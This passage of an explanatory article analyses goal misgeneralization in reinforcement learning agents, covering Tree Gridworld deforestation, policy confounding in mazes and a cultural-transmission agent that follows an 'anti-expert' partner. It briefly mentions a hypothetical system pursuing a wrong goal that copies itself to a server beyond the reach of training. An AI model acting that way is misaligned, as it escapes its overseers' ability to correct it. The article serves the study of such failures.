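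The same is true of the keys. The agent never earned reward for picking one up, and it could observe that each chest used up exactly one key. A person could conclude from this that ten keys are too many for three chests, but the agent had little reason to learn that while chests outnumbered keys.

### Other goals that fit the short episodes

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from 2022, lists three goals that might do similarly well in 25-step episodes:

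- Collect shields and apples.
- Collect shields while there are monsters, and apples.
- Collect exactly five shields, then apples.

The post argues that, of the three goals, collecting both shields and apples best fits the results of the longer test and is also the simplest. Its authors suspect that agents tend to learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training. A simple goal should constrain fewer of the network's parameters, so more possible networks would pursue it, and training would be more likely to find one of them. This is an intuition that they did not test. A commenter thought that the order in which an agent learns things might matter more than how simple they are.

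Changing the number of monsters would help test the list. Every training episode started with five, so an agent could learn the number five without connecting it to the monsters. In a game with two monsters, an agent with the five-shield rule would still collect five shields. An agent that collects shields only while there are monsters would stop when both monsters were gone, and one that collects apples and shields regardless of monsters would continue for the whole episode.

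The 200-step test changes the length of the episode as well as the number of monsters. After step 25, the agent is further into an episode than it ever was in training. If its network has a memory, as the CoinRun agent of Shah and colleagues did, that memory may be in an unfamiliar state, which could affect the agent's behaviour even if it had learned when shields are useful. A 25-step test that starts with no monsters would avoid this problem. If the agent still collected many more shields than an agent moving at random, episode length could not be the reason.

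## Harvesting trees: a shift the agent causes itself

In the coin and maze experiments, researchers edited the level generator between training and test. Tree Gridworld, another game by Shah and colleagues, had no such edit and no separate test. The agent learned in one kind of forest, and its growing skill led it into conditions it had not met before.

### A forest that regrows

The forest is a 10 × 10 grid that starts with ten trees. The agent sees the whole grid and earns 1 point for each tree it chops, which then disappears. On every step with fewer than ten trees standing, a new tree appears in a random empty place with probability

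r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

where n is the number of trees standing and n_max is 10. In the main experiment, r_max was 0.3 and r_min was one in a million. With six trees, for example, r is 0.3 × log 7 / log 11, or 0.243. With no trees, log 1 is zero and only the minimum is left.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for a new tree |
|---|---|---|
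| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 6 | 0.243 | 4.1 steps |
| 3 | 0.173 | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

The middle column is also the reward per step that the agent can sustain at each stock. The agent can chop only the ten trees it started with and the ones that grow later, and over a long run the first ten make almost no difference to the average. An agent that holds the stock at six, by chopping one tree whenever a new one appears, earns 0.243 points per step. No policy can average more than 0.288 indefinitely.

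Overharvesting lowers the sustainable reward gradually until the last tree is gone. Dropping from nine trees to six lowers it by 15%, and dropping from nine to three lowers it by 40%. Chopping the last tree removes almost all of it. If the agent stops chopping with one tree left, the forest takes about 49 steps on average to grow back to ten. If the agent chops that tree, even one new tree takes a million steps on average to appear.

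Most reinforcement learning setups would soften this by restoring the grid at the end of each episode. Shah and colleagues used a setting without episodes, so a bare grid stays bare until a tree happens to grow. They ran one policy on 256 copies of the grid at once to gather experience faster.

### The stock as a moderator that the agent moves

The one-step template from the earlier games leaves out what matters most in this one, so the graph has to be unrolled over time. It is again a reconstruction, although the regrowth equation comes from the paper:

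```
policy now      --->  chopping now   --->  reward now
trees now       --->  chopping now   --->  trees next
trees now       --->  regrowth now   --->  trees next
trees now       --->  trees next     --->  later regrowth and reward
reward now      --->  policy next    --->  chopping next
policy now      --->  policy next
```

The number of trees on the next step is the current number, minus any tree chopped, plus any tree that grows. The arrow from reward to the next policy stands for learning. (In practice the learner updates the policy from batches of experience, and each copy of the grid fetches the latest version every 128 steps.)

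The intended goal, chopping sustainably, concerns the trees the agent can collect over the long run, and the proxy goal, chopping as fast as possible, concerns the trees it collects now. The number of standing trees is a moderator, because it determines whether chopping now helps or harms the long-run total. When all ten places are full, no tree can grow, so chopping one serves both goals by gaining a point and letting regrowth begin. At nine trees, chopping another lowers the chance of regrowth only from 0.288 to 0.275. At one tree, chopping serves the proxy goal but works against the intended one.

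Early in training, the agent moved almost at random and rarely chopped anything, so the forest was usually full. Its lack of skill therefore kept the two goals correlated, because chopping faster served both in a full forest and the agent had almost no experience of a sparse one.

The formula also suggests why the change could be abrupt. Suppose an agent chops 0.2 trees per step however many are standing. The forest regrows at about that rate when it has four trees. Above four, it tends to fill up again, and below four, it tends to shrink until it disappears. If the agent improves to 0.26 trees per step, this tipping point rises to seven trees, and above 0.288 the forest tends to shrink at any size. A real agent slows down as trees become scarce because it has further to walk, but a fully greedy one would still outpace regrowth. With ten trees at random places, the nearest is a little over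 two steps away, so the agent can chop more than 0.4 trees per step. With one tree, the average distance is about 6.7 steps, and there is a more than even chance that no other tree grows before the agent gets there.

The mechanism that changed in Tree Gridworld is the policy, whereas the policies in the earlier games were frozen. The regrowth and reward rules stayed the same throughout, and the number of trees fell because the agent got better at chopping them.

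Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. If a crash predictor trained in summer is used on snowy roads, the shift is an ordinary one, because the predictor didn't cause the snow. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, as its designers intend. The monster game also had an auto-induced shift, although the experimenters changed the length of the episodes as well.

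An agent can cause such a shift without having any incentive to. Krueger and colleagues note that a learner concerned only with its current reward gains nothing by changing its future inputs, but they warn that removing an incentive for a behaviour doesn't prohibit it, and it may still occur incidentally. A chopper that ignores the future clears the forest incidentally.

### Four points in one run

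Shah and colleagues mark four points, A to D, in a single run. Reward rose from A as the agent learned to chop, and peaked just before B. By then it was chopping even when few trees were left, and most of the 256 grids lost all their trees. The agent then got almost no reward for a long time. At C, it had learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the forest and the reward began to recover. At D, it was chopping sustainably.

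The policy and the number of trees changed together during the run, so the run's history alone can't show how the policy had changed. At A, for example, the grid nearly always had ten trees, so there is little evidence of what that policy would have done with two. The researchers therefore froze copies of the policy from different points in training and tested each in grids with a fixed number of trees.

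They fixed the number by making every chopped tree regrow immediately somewhere on the grid. For each stock from one to ten, they ran the frozen policy 100 times for 200 steps and compared its score with two reference policies. If R is the policy's total reward, R_random is the average for an agent moving at random and R_greedy is the average for an agent that always goes after trees, then

affinity = (R − R_random) / (R_greedy − R_random)

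In a hypothetical case where the random agent collects 5 trees, the greedy agent 45 and the trained policy 25, the affinity is (25 − 5)/(45 − 5), or 0.5. A value of 0 means roughly random behaviour, and a value of 1 means roughly greedy behaviour.

| Point | Trees usually standing | Affinity for trees |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | The policy is still roughly random |
| B | Falling, to none in most grids | Clearly above zero even with 1–3 trees |
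| C | Recovering | Near zero with 1–3 trees |
| D | 6–9 | Near zero with 1–6 trees, rising sharply from 7 |

In causal terms, the affinity test is the experiment's real intervention. Trees regrow immediately, so chopping no longer affects the stock, and the policy is frozen, so reward no longer affects the policy. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes interventions that a learner can adapt to from those made after its policy is settled. The affinity test is of the second kind, whereas the agent could adapt to the deforestation in the main run and eventually did.

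The test shows that the agent at B had not learned to protect a sparse forest, and that the agent at D treated sparse and full forests very differently. The threshold at D also makes sense given the regrowth formula. Waiting for a tenth tree would waste time because nothing grows on a full grid, and the sustainable reward is already 0.260 with seven trees and 0.275 with eight. *Sustainable* therefore fairly describes what the agent did in its own forest.

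It is less clear that the agent at D understood sustainability. In the test grids, chopping does no lasting harm, so the best policy is to chop as fast as possible however many trees are left. The agent at D lost points by chopping less when there were six trees or fewer. It seems to have learned a rule such as "leave the trees alone when there are few of them", which works for one regrowth formula but not another. B calls for the same caution, because the test measures how fast the agent chops but not what it expects to happen to the forest.

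Another limitation, according to Shah and colleagues, is that the agent tends to chop nearby trees first in the main run, so the remaining trees are further away than in the test, where trees start at random places. They consider affinity a useful proxy for behaviour during training rather than an exact account of it.

### When no tree can return

In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth probability to zero. An empty grid then stays empty, because the rest of the formula is also zero when no trees are standing. The agent drove the trees extinct and never recovered.

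The two versions differ in only one mechanism, and only on a grid without trees. Until a grid loses its last tree, the agent has the same kinds of experience in both. The later recovery in the main experiment therefore depends partly on how the forest regrows. With a one-in-a-million chance per step on each bare grid, 256 bare grids together produce a new tree about every 3,900 steps. If the agent happens to leave that tree standing for a while, the grid soon fills with trees, and the learner receives the evidence it had been missing. A few grids may also never have lost all their trees. With a minimum of zero, the learner gets no new evidence once every grid is bare.

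A common hope about continual learning is that an agent which keeps training will correct its own mistakes. It can do this only if it can make a mistake and still receive informative rewards afterwards. Shah and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which a system pursuing the wrong goal copies itself to a server where training no longer reaches it.

### Habits that distort their own evidence

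The early agent's policy determined which forests it learned from. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, study a closely related effect that they call policy confounding. An agent's policy influences both its current and later observations, so the policy can create correlations between them that would disappear if the agent behaved differently. Suau and colleagues contrast this with the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, who deliberately built the correlations into the training levels.

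Suau and colleagues' main example is a maze with two goals, green and purple. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which goal will earn it 1 point. It loses 1 point for reaching the other goal and 0.1 for each step. A sensible agent might learn to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still choose correctly. Suau and colleagues then added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization, the algorithm from the CoinRun experiments, could no longer choose the right goal.

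The formal definition compares seeing with intervening, as in the barometer example. Let Φ(s) be the part of the situation s that the agent goes by, such as its location in the maze. The policy π confounds this representation if, for some situation and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what the agent will observe next. The left side is the reward in the situations that the policy actually leads to. The right side covers every situation that looks the same to the agent, including those it would never reach by itself. An agent that has learned the two paths always earns 1 point at the green goal. If someone places it there, it may gain or lose a point, depending on the signal.

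Tree Gridworld fits this definition if the agent's network initially responded little to the number of trees standing. Suppose its output depended only on the trees near the agent. Under the early policy, chopping one of them left a nearly full forest, where a new tree appears with probability 0.288 per step. If someone instead leaves only one tree, just as close to the agent, the local view is the same, but chopping that tree leaves an empty grid, where the probability is one in a million. We don't know whether the network ignored the number of trees. The affinity at B shows that the agent would chop in sparse forests, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

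In the experiments of Suau and colleagues, however, the agent explored widely at first and then settled on a few efficient paths. Its performance on the altered maze rose while it explored and fell once it had settled. The tree-chopping agent's experience was narrowest while it was still behaving randomly, and broadened as it became competent. It also left familiar conditions without any outside change, whereas the maze agent left its path only because the environment changed.

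This difference affects which remedies would work. Suau and colleagues suggest broadening the agent's experience, for example by making it explore more or training it on a large store of data from earlier policies. In the signal maze, replacing 20% of the actions with random ones was enough to keep performance from falling. In Tree Gridworld, however, random behaviour kept the forest full, and a store of early data would consist mostly of full grids. Starting some grids with one or two trees would not help for long, because a clumsy agent would let them fill up within about 50 steps. The experimenters would have to keep thinning the forest until the agent had learned how to act in a sparse one.

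The follow-up paper by Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, looks at how the learning algorithm weighs rare experience. Many algorithms train the policy on the advantage of an action, which is the value of that action minus the value the critic expects in the situation. Suau proves that one can rewrite the advantage as

A = (1 − P) × (Q − Q′)

where Q is the value of the action and P is how often this combination of situation and action occurs among all those that the agent's representation lumps together. Q′ is the average value of the other combinations in that group. A common combination has a P close to 1, so its advantage shrinks, while a rare one keeps nearly its full weight.

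Suau illustrates this with a corridor that has a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent has to fetch the key first. At the last square before the door, an agent moving at random has the key 83% of the time, and an agent that takes the best action 90% of the time has it in 99.9% of cases. Moving towards the door with the key is always worth 1 point, but as the policy improves, the advantage of doing so falls from 0.305 to 0.006. The advantage of moving towards the door without the key falls from −0.695 to −0.994. The rare mistake therefore produces a much stronger signal than the common success, and this signal discourages the agent from ignoring the key.

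In three small environments, agents trained on advantages coped well when moved off their usual path, but agents trained on raw action values did not. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, as most implementations of proximal policy optimization do, removed the benefit. Suau thinks this explains why the agents in the first paper failed even though their algorithm used advantages. The environments were designed to expose policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex ones.

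The benefit probably wouldn't carry over to the early tree-chopping agent. Giving more weight to rare experience helps only if the experience occurs, and an agent that rarely chops hardly ever sees a forest with one or two trees. Shah and colleagues also used a different training algorithm, introduced in *V-MPO* (2019), which weights each action by an exponential function of its advantage and then normalises the weights. An action with a strongly negative advantage gets almost no weight, so the learner mostly imitates actions that went well and isn't pushed hard away from the rare ones that went badly.

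### An unintended goal or unfinished learning

The case for calling this goal misgeneralization depends on how Shah and colleagues apply their definition to an agent that never stops learning. They treat each moment as a test and everything the agent has experienced so far as its training. Just before B, the agent had always been rewarded for getting better at chopping. That experience was consistent with a range of goals, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. The deforestation shows that the agent's goal was too close to chopping as fast as possible.

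A commenter in the forum discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* disagrees and calls the case a failure of capability. The agent could keep learning and ended up doing what its designers wanted. The commenter argues that a simple learner has to make a mistake once to learn from it, so making it only once is fairly impressive, though a more sophisticated learner might have had the foresight to avoid it.

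The recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depended on the minimum regrowth. Two agents at B could have exactly the same policy, one with a minimum of one in a million and the other with a minimum of zero. It would be odd to say that only the second had an unintended goal, just because its trees couldn't grow back.

The two sides are also judging different things. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, a frozen policy usually doesn't count as an agent, but the policy together with its training process does. The commenter emphasises that the training process in Tree Gridworld did eventually adapt to the effects of chopping. Shah and colleagues are describing the policy as it was at B, and that policy cleared the forest.

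Short-sightedness is harder to rule out as a rival explanation in Tree Gridworld than in CoinRun, where the proxy goal concerned something other than the coin. Both goals in Tree Gridworld concern the same reward for the same trees and differ mainly in how much weight they give to the future. An agent that cared only about the next few rewards would chop as fast as possible.

The training objective might have been short-sighted itself, in which case the designers would have rewarded the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues don't state the discount factor for this game, but they based their algorithm's settings on the Atari experiments in *V-MPO*, which used 0.997 per step for agents trained on one game and 0.99 for agents trained on many. Suppose one tree is left, and the agent waits 49 steps for the forest to fill up and then collects 0.26 trees per step. With a discount factor γ, this plan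 is worth roughly

γ^49 × 0.26 / (1 − γ)

which is 16 points if γ is 0.99 and 75 points if it is 0.997. Chopping the last tree immediately is worth 1 point and almost nothing afterwards. The plan only breaks even with a discount factor of about 0.96. If Shah and colleagues used either of the Atari values, the objective strongly favoured patience, and any short-sightedness was in what the agent had learned.

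Such learned short-sightedness could arise because the agent's estimates of future reward came mostly from experience in full forests. In the Atari settings, the algorithm learns from stretches of 63 steps and uses its critic to estimate the value of everything after that. Before B, the critic had been trained on few sparse grids and hardly any bare ones, so it had little basis for predicting that rewards would stop.

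This suggests a third reading, in which the agent valued the long run but was wrong about how trees grow back. If they grew back with probability 0.288 however many were left, chopping as fast as possible would be sustainable. An agent that had learned this from full forests would behave like one that only wanted to chop quickly. Affinity can't distinguish the two because it measures only how the agent acts. The definition by Shah and colleagues applies to both, since it doesn't require an internal goal, but the case is less informative about what the agent was trying to do than the coin or the cheese.

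The evidence also falls a little short of the paper's own standards. Shah and colleagues want each example to have an attributable goal, meaning a non-trivial task on which the agent does nearly as well as possible. The agent's affinity for sparse trees at B was only "non-trivial", which is weaker than doing nearly as well as possible. They also require that the agent could learn the intended task with a little tuning, but sustainable chopping took a long time to emerge. Much of that time may have gone into waiting for trees. A fairer test would take the policy from B, keep supplying it with sparse forests and compare how quickly it and an untrained network learn to spare the last trees.

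Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would acquire that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner actually does it. The incentive to spare trees was present from the beginning and revealed to this learner, as its later behaviour shows, but the policy at B did not pursue it. With these terms, we don't have to choose between saying that learning was unfinished and saying that the agent used its skill in a way its designers did not want. Both are true, and the second makes the example relevant to goal misgeneralization, even if "goal" is somewhat too strong a word.

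### What repetitions and a related game add

Shah and colleagues show one randomly chosen run and report the same pattern with other random seeds. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* counts the 256 grids as 256 repetitions, but a single policy controlled them all, so they are one repetition of the learning process. The post describes the run as a move from a simple rule, chopping regardless of how many trees remain, to a more complex rule that depends on that number. That describes the run well, but simplicity may not be why the simple rule came first, since the agent had no use for the more complex rule in the early forest.

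There is little independent evidence. Shah and colleagues did not release code for the game, so a 2024 course project, *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization*, rebuilt it from the paper's description, with more detailed graphics and an agent trained with proximal policy optimization. A short training run worked, but the project still listed reproducing the deforestation and measuring affinity as next steps. The description is therefore complete enough to build the game, but the project does not establish whether the collapse depends on the original algorithm.

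The original researchers also had to search for a version that worked. Rohin Shah recalls in *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* that they first wanted a never-ending version of the monster game but found no algorithm that could learn it. They then removed the shields and adjusted some settings. The result shows that such a collapse can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it would.

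A lone harvester need not go through a collapse. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes an older game with a regrowth rule similar to Tree Gridworld's. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and an area that loses all of them stays empty for the rest of the episode. A single agent's rewards rose steadily during training until it was harvesting almost optimally. The game restored the apples after every 1,000 steps, so an agent that cleared an area went without its apples for at most the rest of one episode, then tried again in a full orchard. The resets may be why learning went more smoothly than in Tree Gridworld, but the map and the learning algorithm were also different. Running Tree Gridworld with regular resets would isolate their effect.

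Groups of agents in the apple game did see their harvest collapse. For about 900 episodes, they were unskilled enough to leave plenty of apples. They then became so efficient that they exhausted the supply, and at the low point, around episode 1,500, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. The harvest later recovered for a different reason than in Tree Gridworld: the agents learned to make more use of a beam that removed a rival for 25 steps, so fewer of them were harvesting at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. Each agent had little to gain from sparing apples that others would take, unlike the lone tree-chopper, which would have benefited from its own restraint.

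## Cultural transmission: following a partner who is always right

In the games so far, the agent could see the objects that earned it reward, even when it learned to pursue something else. In this last environment, the agent has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, but nothing about the spheres shows the order. The agent learned to follow a second character that knows it. When researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too.

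### Spheres in a secret order

DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team built the environment to study cultural transmission, the passing of knowledge from one individual to another. The team wanted an agent that could learn a route by watching someone else follow it. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated square world between 16 and 37 metres across, with bumpy ground and obstacles. The agent senses this world with 196 simulated laser rays. Each ray returns the distance to the first object it hits, the object's type and, for a sphere, its colour.

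At the start of each 1,800-step episode, the level generator places the spheres and draws an order at random. The order is a cycle that the agent can repeat, and either direction counts as correct. The first sphere the agent enters always earns 1 point. After that, it gains 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and loses 1 point for entering a wrong one. After a mistake, scoring restarts from the sphere it just entered.

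With n spheres there are (n − 1)! cycles, counting the two directions separately, and two of them are correct. An agent that picks one at random is therefore right with probability

2/(n − 1)!

Wandering from sphere to sphere at random does not earn reward either. After the first sphere or a mistake, two of the other spheres are correct, one for each direction. After a correct move, the direction is settled and only one is correct. So in the long run 2/n of random visits are correct, and the average reward per visit is 4/n − 1.

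| Spheres | Chance of guessing the order | Average reward per random visit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 in 12 | −0.20 |
| 6 | 1 in 60 | −0.33 |

This probably explains why agents learned to avoid the spheres altogether when Bhoopchand and colleagues trained them alone in worlds with five spheres.

The partner is a scripted bot that receives the order from the program and always follows it. The bot averaged 23.5 points in a typical five-sphere game. The agent's reward depends only on its own visits to the spheres, so it earns nothing for copying the bot or staying near it.

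### A common cause that the agent cannot see

The causal graph, again a reconstruction, is close to the barometer's:

```
hidden order  --->  bot's path  --->  observation
hidden order  --->  reward
observation   --->  action      --->  reward
past reward   --->  observation
```

The goal variable is the hidden order, and the proxy variable is the bot's path. The order causes both the path and the reward, just as air pressure causes both the movement of a barometer's needle and the rain. The general template also has an arrow from the goal variable to the observation. That arrow is missing here, so the agent can't observe the order directly and has only the bot's path to go by.

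In training, any order the agent sees the bot follow is certain to be correct. If someone instead made the bot follow a random order through five spheres, the chance of it being correct would be 1 in 12. This gap is much larger than in the barometer example, where the chance of rain was 0.8 when the needle read low on its own and 0.31 when someone pushed it down by hand.

Bhoopchand and colleagues give a short argument for why the order has to be hidden. Suppose the agent could observe everything that affects its reward and learned a separate value for every possible situation, as in a table. Each situation would already include the correct order. The bot's movements don't affect the reward, so the agent would learn nothing more from them about the value of its actions and would have no reason to learn to follow. In the graph, the bot's path is connected to the reward only through the order,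 so once the agent knows the order, the path gives it no further information about the reward.

The argument assumes that the agent can see the order and that it uses a table, but here the order is hidden and the agent uses a neural network. The second assumption matters because a network responds similarly to similar inputs and may never learn to tell some situations apart. The CoinRun agent ran past coins in plain view, so an agent might also learn to follow a conspicuous bot even if it could see the order. Following the bot was so useful because the order was hidden, which made the bot the agent's best source of information about the goal. In CoinRun, the proxy instead let the agent avoid looking for the coin.

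### Memory, disappearances and a tracking loss

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested which parts of the training setup were necessary by removing them one at a time and training ten agents for each version. The agents scored about zero when the setup lacked a memory, the bot or a training signal for tracking the bot.

Memory adds an arrow from earlier observations to later actions. An agent without memory can react to where the bot is now, but it can't connect the bot's route with anything that happens later.

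During training, the bot also vanished and reappeared at random, a technique called expert dropout. While the bot is invisible, the graph has no arrow from its path to the observation, and the agent can keep scoring only if it remembers the route. Agents whose bot was always present learned to follow it but could not continue without it. Agents trained with dropout continued for several 900-step periods after the bot had left, although their training episodes lasted only 1,800 steps.

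The tracking signal, which the team calls an attention loss, penalizes the network during training for failing to predict the bot's current position relative to the agent. Without it, agents ignored the bot. When the team examined the agents' memories, they found a few units that showed whether the bot was present, but only in agents trained with this loss.

The loss for this extra signal depends on knowing where the bot is, not on going there, so an agent that always ran away from the bot could satisfy it just as well. The signal therefore does not make this a case of incorrect training feedback. The case seems closer to the maze experiment in which Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in six grids and the cheese in only one. In both cases, the researchers made the proxy easier to learn without rewarding it. Still, this example is slightly less clear-cut than CoinRun, where no part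 of the training signal referred to the proxy.

### Changing what the bot does

Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed a design from studies of imitation in animals to check that the agent gets its route from the bot. In those studies, a task has two equally good solutions, and each animal sees only one demonstrated. Here, the two solutions are the two directions around the cycle. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the bot's direction.

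Choosing the bot's direction intervenes on its path without changing the order or the reward rule. Neither direction gives more reward, so the match is strong evidence that the bot's path causally affects the agent's actions. But it doesn't show what the agent is pursuing. An agent whose only goal was to visit the spheres correctly would also copy the bot, since both demonstrations are correct.

The researchers also added noise to the bot's movements, though the agent had never encountered such noise in training. With up to 30% noise, the agent still worked out the route and continued after the bot left. With 50%, it could succeed by following the bot while it was there. Beyond that, the bot moved too erratically to help. This resembles the loose needle, but the noisy bot was still following the correct order, so the test measures how well the agent reads a poor demonstration, not whether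 it would reject a false one.

Four further tests varied whether the bot was present and whether it was right. The team plotted one episode of each, and changed the bot's behaviour halfway through, after 900 steps:

| First half | Second half | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | No bot | Could not solve the task |
| Bot correct | No bot | Continued the correct route |
| Bot correct | Bot wrong | Followed the bot |
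| Bot wrong | No bot | Continued the wrong route |

The second and third rows make the most informative comparison. In both episodes, the agent had watched a correct demonstration for 900 steps. When the bot disappeared, the agent continued correctly from memory, but when the bot stayed and went wrong, the agent followed it. Ignorance of the order is therefore unlikely to explain the failure in the third row, since the agent had just been through the correct route many times.

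The last row shows that the agent repeated the wrong route without the bot present, even though the route was losing it points.

These single episodes show what the agent can do, but not how often it does so. The journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), leaves the noise test and the midway switch out of its main text but keeps the other three rows of the table.

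The tests also don't show what the agent copies. It might remember the order of the colours or just the path over the ground, since the two always went together within an episode. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the bot disappears, without changing their order. An agent that remembered the order would go to the spheres' new positions, while one that remembered the path would go to their old ones.

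### The anti-expert

Shah and colleagues gave the same agent two new partners, a bot that acted at random and an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent kept following its partner. With the anti-expert, it scored far worse than a random policy.

An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends an episode with 0 or 1 point, because the first sphere it enters is always correct and it rarely enters many others. An agent that follows a bad partner can score far lower. With five spheres and the correct order A, B, C, D, E, a partner that goes A, C, E, B, D is wrong at every sphere after the first. If that partner visited spheres as quickly as the bot that averaged 23.5 points, an agent that kept up with it would end with about −21, so the agent's skill at running, jumping and following would make its score worse.

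The two partners are different interventions. A partner that ignores the order breaks the arrow from the hidden order to the partner's path, so the path carries no information about the order. The anti-expert's path still depends on the order, but by a different rule. With five spheres, the answer can even be worked out from the path, because each sphere has four possible neighbours in the cycle and the anti-expert joins it to the two wrong ones. An agent that understood its partner could do as well with a reliable anti-expert as with an expert, apart from the time it took to realise which one it had.

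The tests with new partners also removed dropout, so the partner was visible for the whole episode. This second change from training could have affected the agent by itself. The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* lists zero dropout as outside the agent's training range. At the lowest training setting, the bot had a 2 in 1,800 chance per step of vanishing or reappearing, so about 14% of episodes would have had neither. Such episodes were much rarer at higher settings.

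Shah and colleagues also ran the agent with the ordinary expert and no dropout. In their videos of these episodes, the agent does about as well as the expert. These episodes differ from those with the anti-expert only in the rule that sets the partner's path, so the partner's constant presence can't explain the agent's low score with the anti-expert.

### Past rewards as a second source

The agent had another way to find out about the order. Its network received the reward from the previous step as an input, so it could observe each penalty as it happened:

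```
hidden order  --->  reward now  --->  next observation  --->  next action
```

In the behaviour Shah and colleagues would have wanted, the agent follows the anti-expert to the first two spheres, receives a penalty at the second, and then stops following and explores until it finds the correct order. They point out that it is straightforward in principle for the agent to realise it is going to the wrong places.

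An agent can explore without losing many points. Five spheres allow only 12 cycles, counting the two directions as one, and each point gained or lost rules out some of them. An agent with a perfect memory never has to make more than three wrong visits to find the right cycle, which can be shown by going through the possible cases. Each wrong visit leaves it 2 points worse off than a correct one, so it loses at most about 6 points by searching, in a game where the bot averages 23.5.

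But training never gave the agent a reason to treat its rewards as evidence against the bot. The bot was right in every episode, so an agent that followed it accurately received no penalties. A penalty while the bot was there meant that the agent had strayed from the bot's route, perhaps by touching the wrong sphere on the way, and the best response was to follow more closely. An agent that had learned this would respond to the anti-expert's penalties by following it more closely, when it should stop following it.

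Bhoopchand and colleagues found a unit in the agent's memory whose activity fits this explanation. The unit became active whenever the agent entered a sphere. When the agent was alone, the activity was weaker if entering the sphere brought a penalty, but when the bot was present, penalties no longer had this effect. The team suspects that the unit reflects an expectation of reward. If so, the network did register penalties, but its expectation of reward depended less on them when the bot was present. This is only one unit out of 512, observed in a few episodes, and nobody has altered its activity to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

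Unlike the maze with the yellow line, this game has a reward rule that covers every test episode, and the agent receives the corrections while making the mistake. But the network is frozen, so the agent can respond to them only in ways it learned during training.

### A training run that ended in experimentation

In one of the team's training runs, the agent did learn to find the order by itself. To follow what happened, we need the team's measure of how much an agent gains from the bot. Let E be the bot's score, and let A_full, A_half and A_solo be the agent's scores when the bot is present throughout, for the first half only, or not at all. The measure is

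CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

If the bot scores 20, three idealised agents compare as follows:

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows but can't remember | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't need the bot | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The run took place in a small, flat world with four spheres and no obstacles. The agent made little progress at first, then learned to follow the bot, and CT rose to 0.75. Next it learned to remember the route, and CT approached 1. Finally, CT fell back towards 0 while the agent's score continued to rise. By then the agent could try the spheres in different orders, notice which order earned points and stick to it. It outscored the bot because, according to the journal version, the bot always walked to the centre of each sphere, although touching the edge is enough.

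This kind of network could therefore learn to use the arrow from past reward to action, but it needed to train with a partner, since agents trained alone never learned to experiment. Following the bot may have first taught the agent that going from sphere to sphere can earn reward. Dropout would then have left the agent alone in some episodes before it had seen the whole order, when it could earn more only by testing the spheres.

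Bhoopchand and colleagues avoided the last, independent phase because they wanted an agent that was good at learning from others. They give their reason as "quite simply expediency". For their main agent, they used a program that adjusted the difficulty of the training worlds. It added bigger, bumpier or more cluttered worlds when CT rose above 0.85, and narrowed the range again when CT fell below 0.75. In a simpler run where only the size of the world varied, this kept CT above 0.7 and the agent never reached that phase. The team also required an average CT of at least 0.80 when they chose which version of the main agent to analyse.

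This adds an arrow from the policy to the level generator in the training process. In Tree Gridworld, the agent changed its own conditions by chopping trees, whereas here a program changed them in response to the agent so that the bot would stay useful.

The cultural transmission example shows that a useful skill can bring an unintended goal with it, but it tells us less about how often this happens when designers have no interest in the proxy. The team deliberately preserved the agent's dependence on its partner, and under ordinary training that dependence might have faded, as it did in the small world. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) present the result as behaviour they did not design, and the forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* says that the examples found "in the wild", including this one, needed no coaxing.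 Both are right that nobody was trying to produce an agent that would follow a bad partner. In this respect, the example is better evidence than the corner maze, where researchers changed the level generator so that the cheese was always in the corner.

We also don't know how the independent agent would behave with an anti-expert. A CT near 0 means that the agent scores about as well without the bot as with it, but the agent might still follow the bot when one is there. Pairing that agent with the anti-expert would directly test whether learning to experiment is enough to prevent the failure.

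### Was following the wrong thing to learn?

A sceptic might say that the agent did nothing wrong, because its partner had been right in every training episode and following it was the sensible policy. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe training as producing an approximately Bayes-optimal learner, one that updates its beliefs about each new task in nearly the best way given the tasks it trained on. Such a learner has no reason to prepare for partners that never appeared in training.

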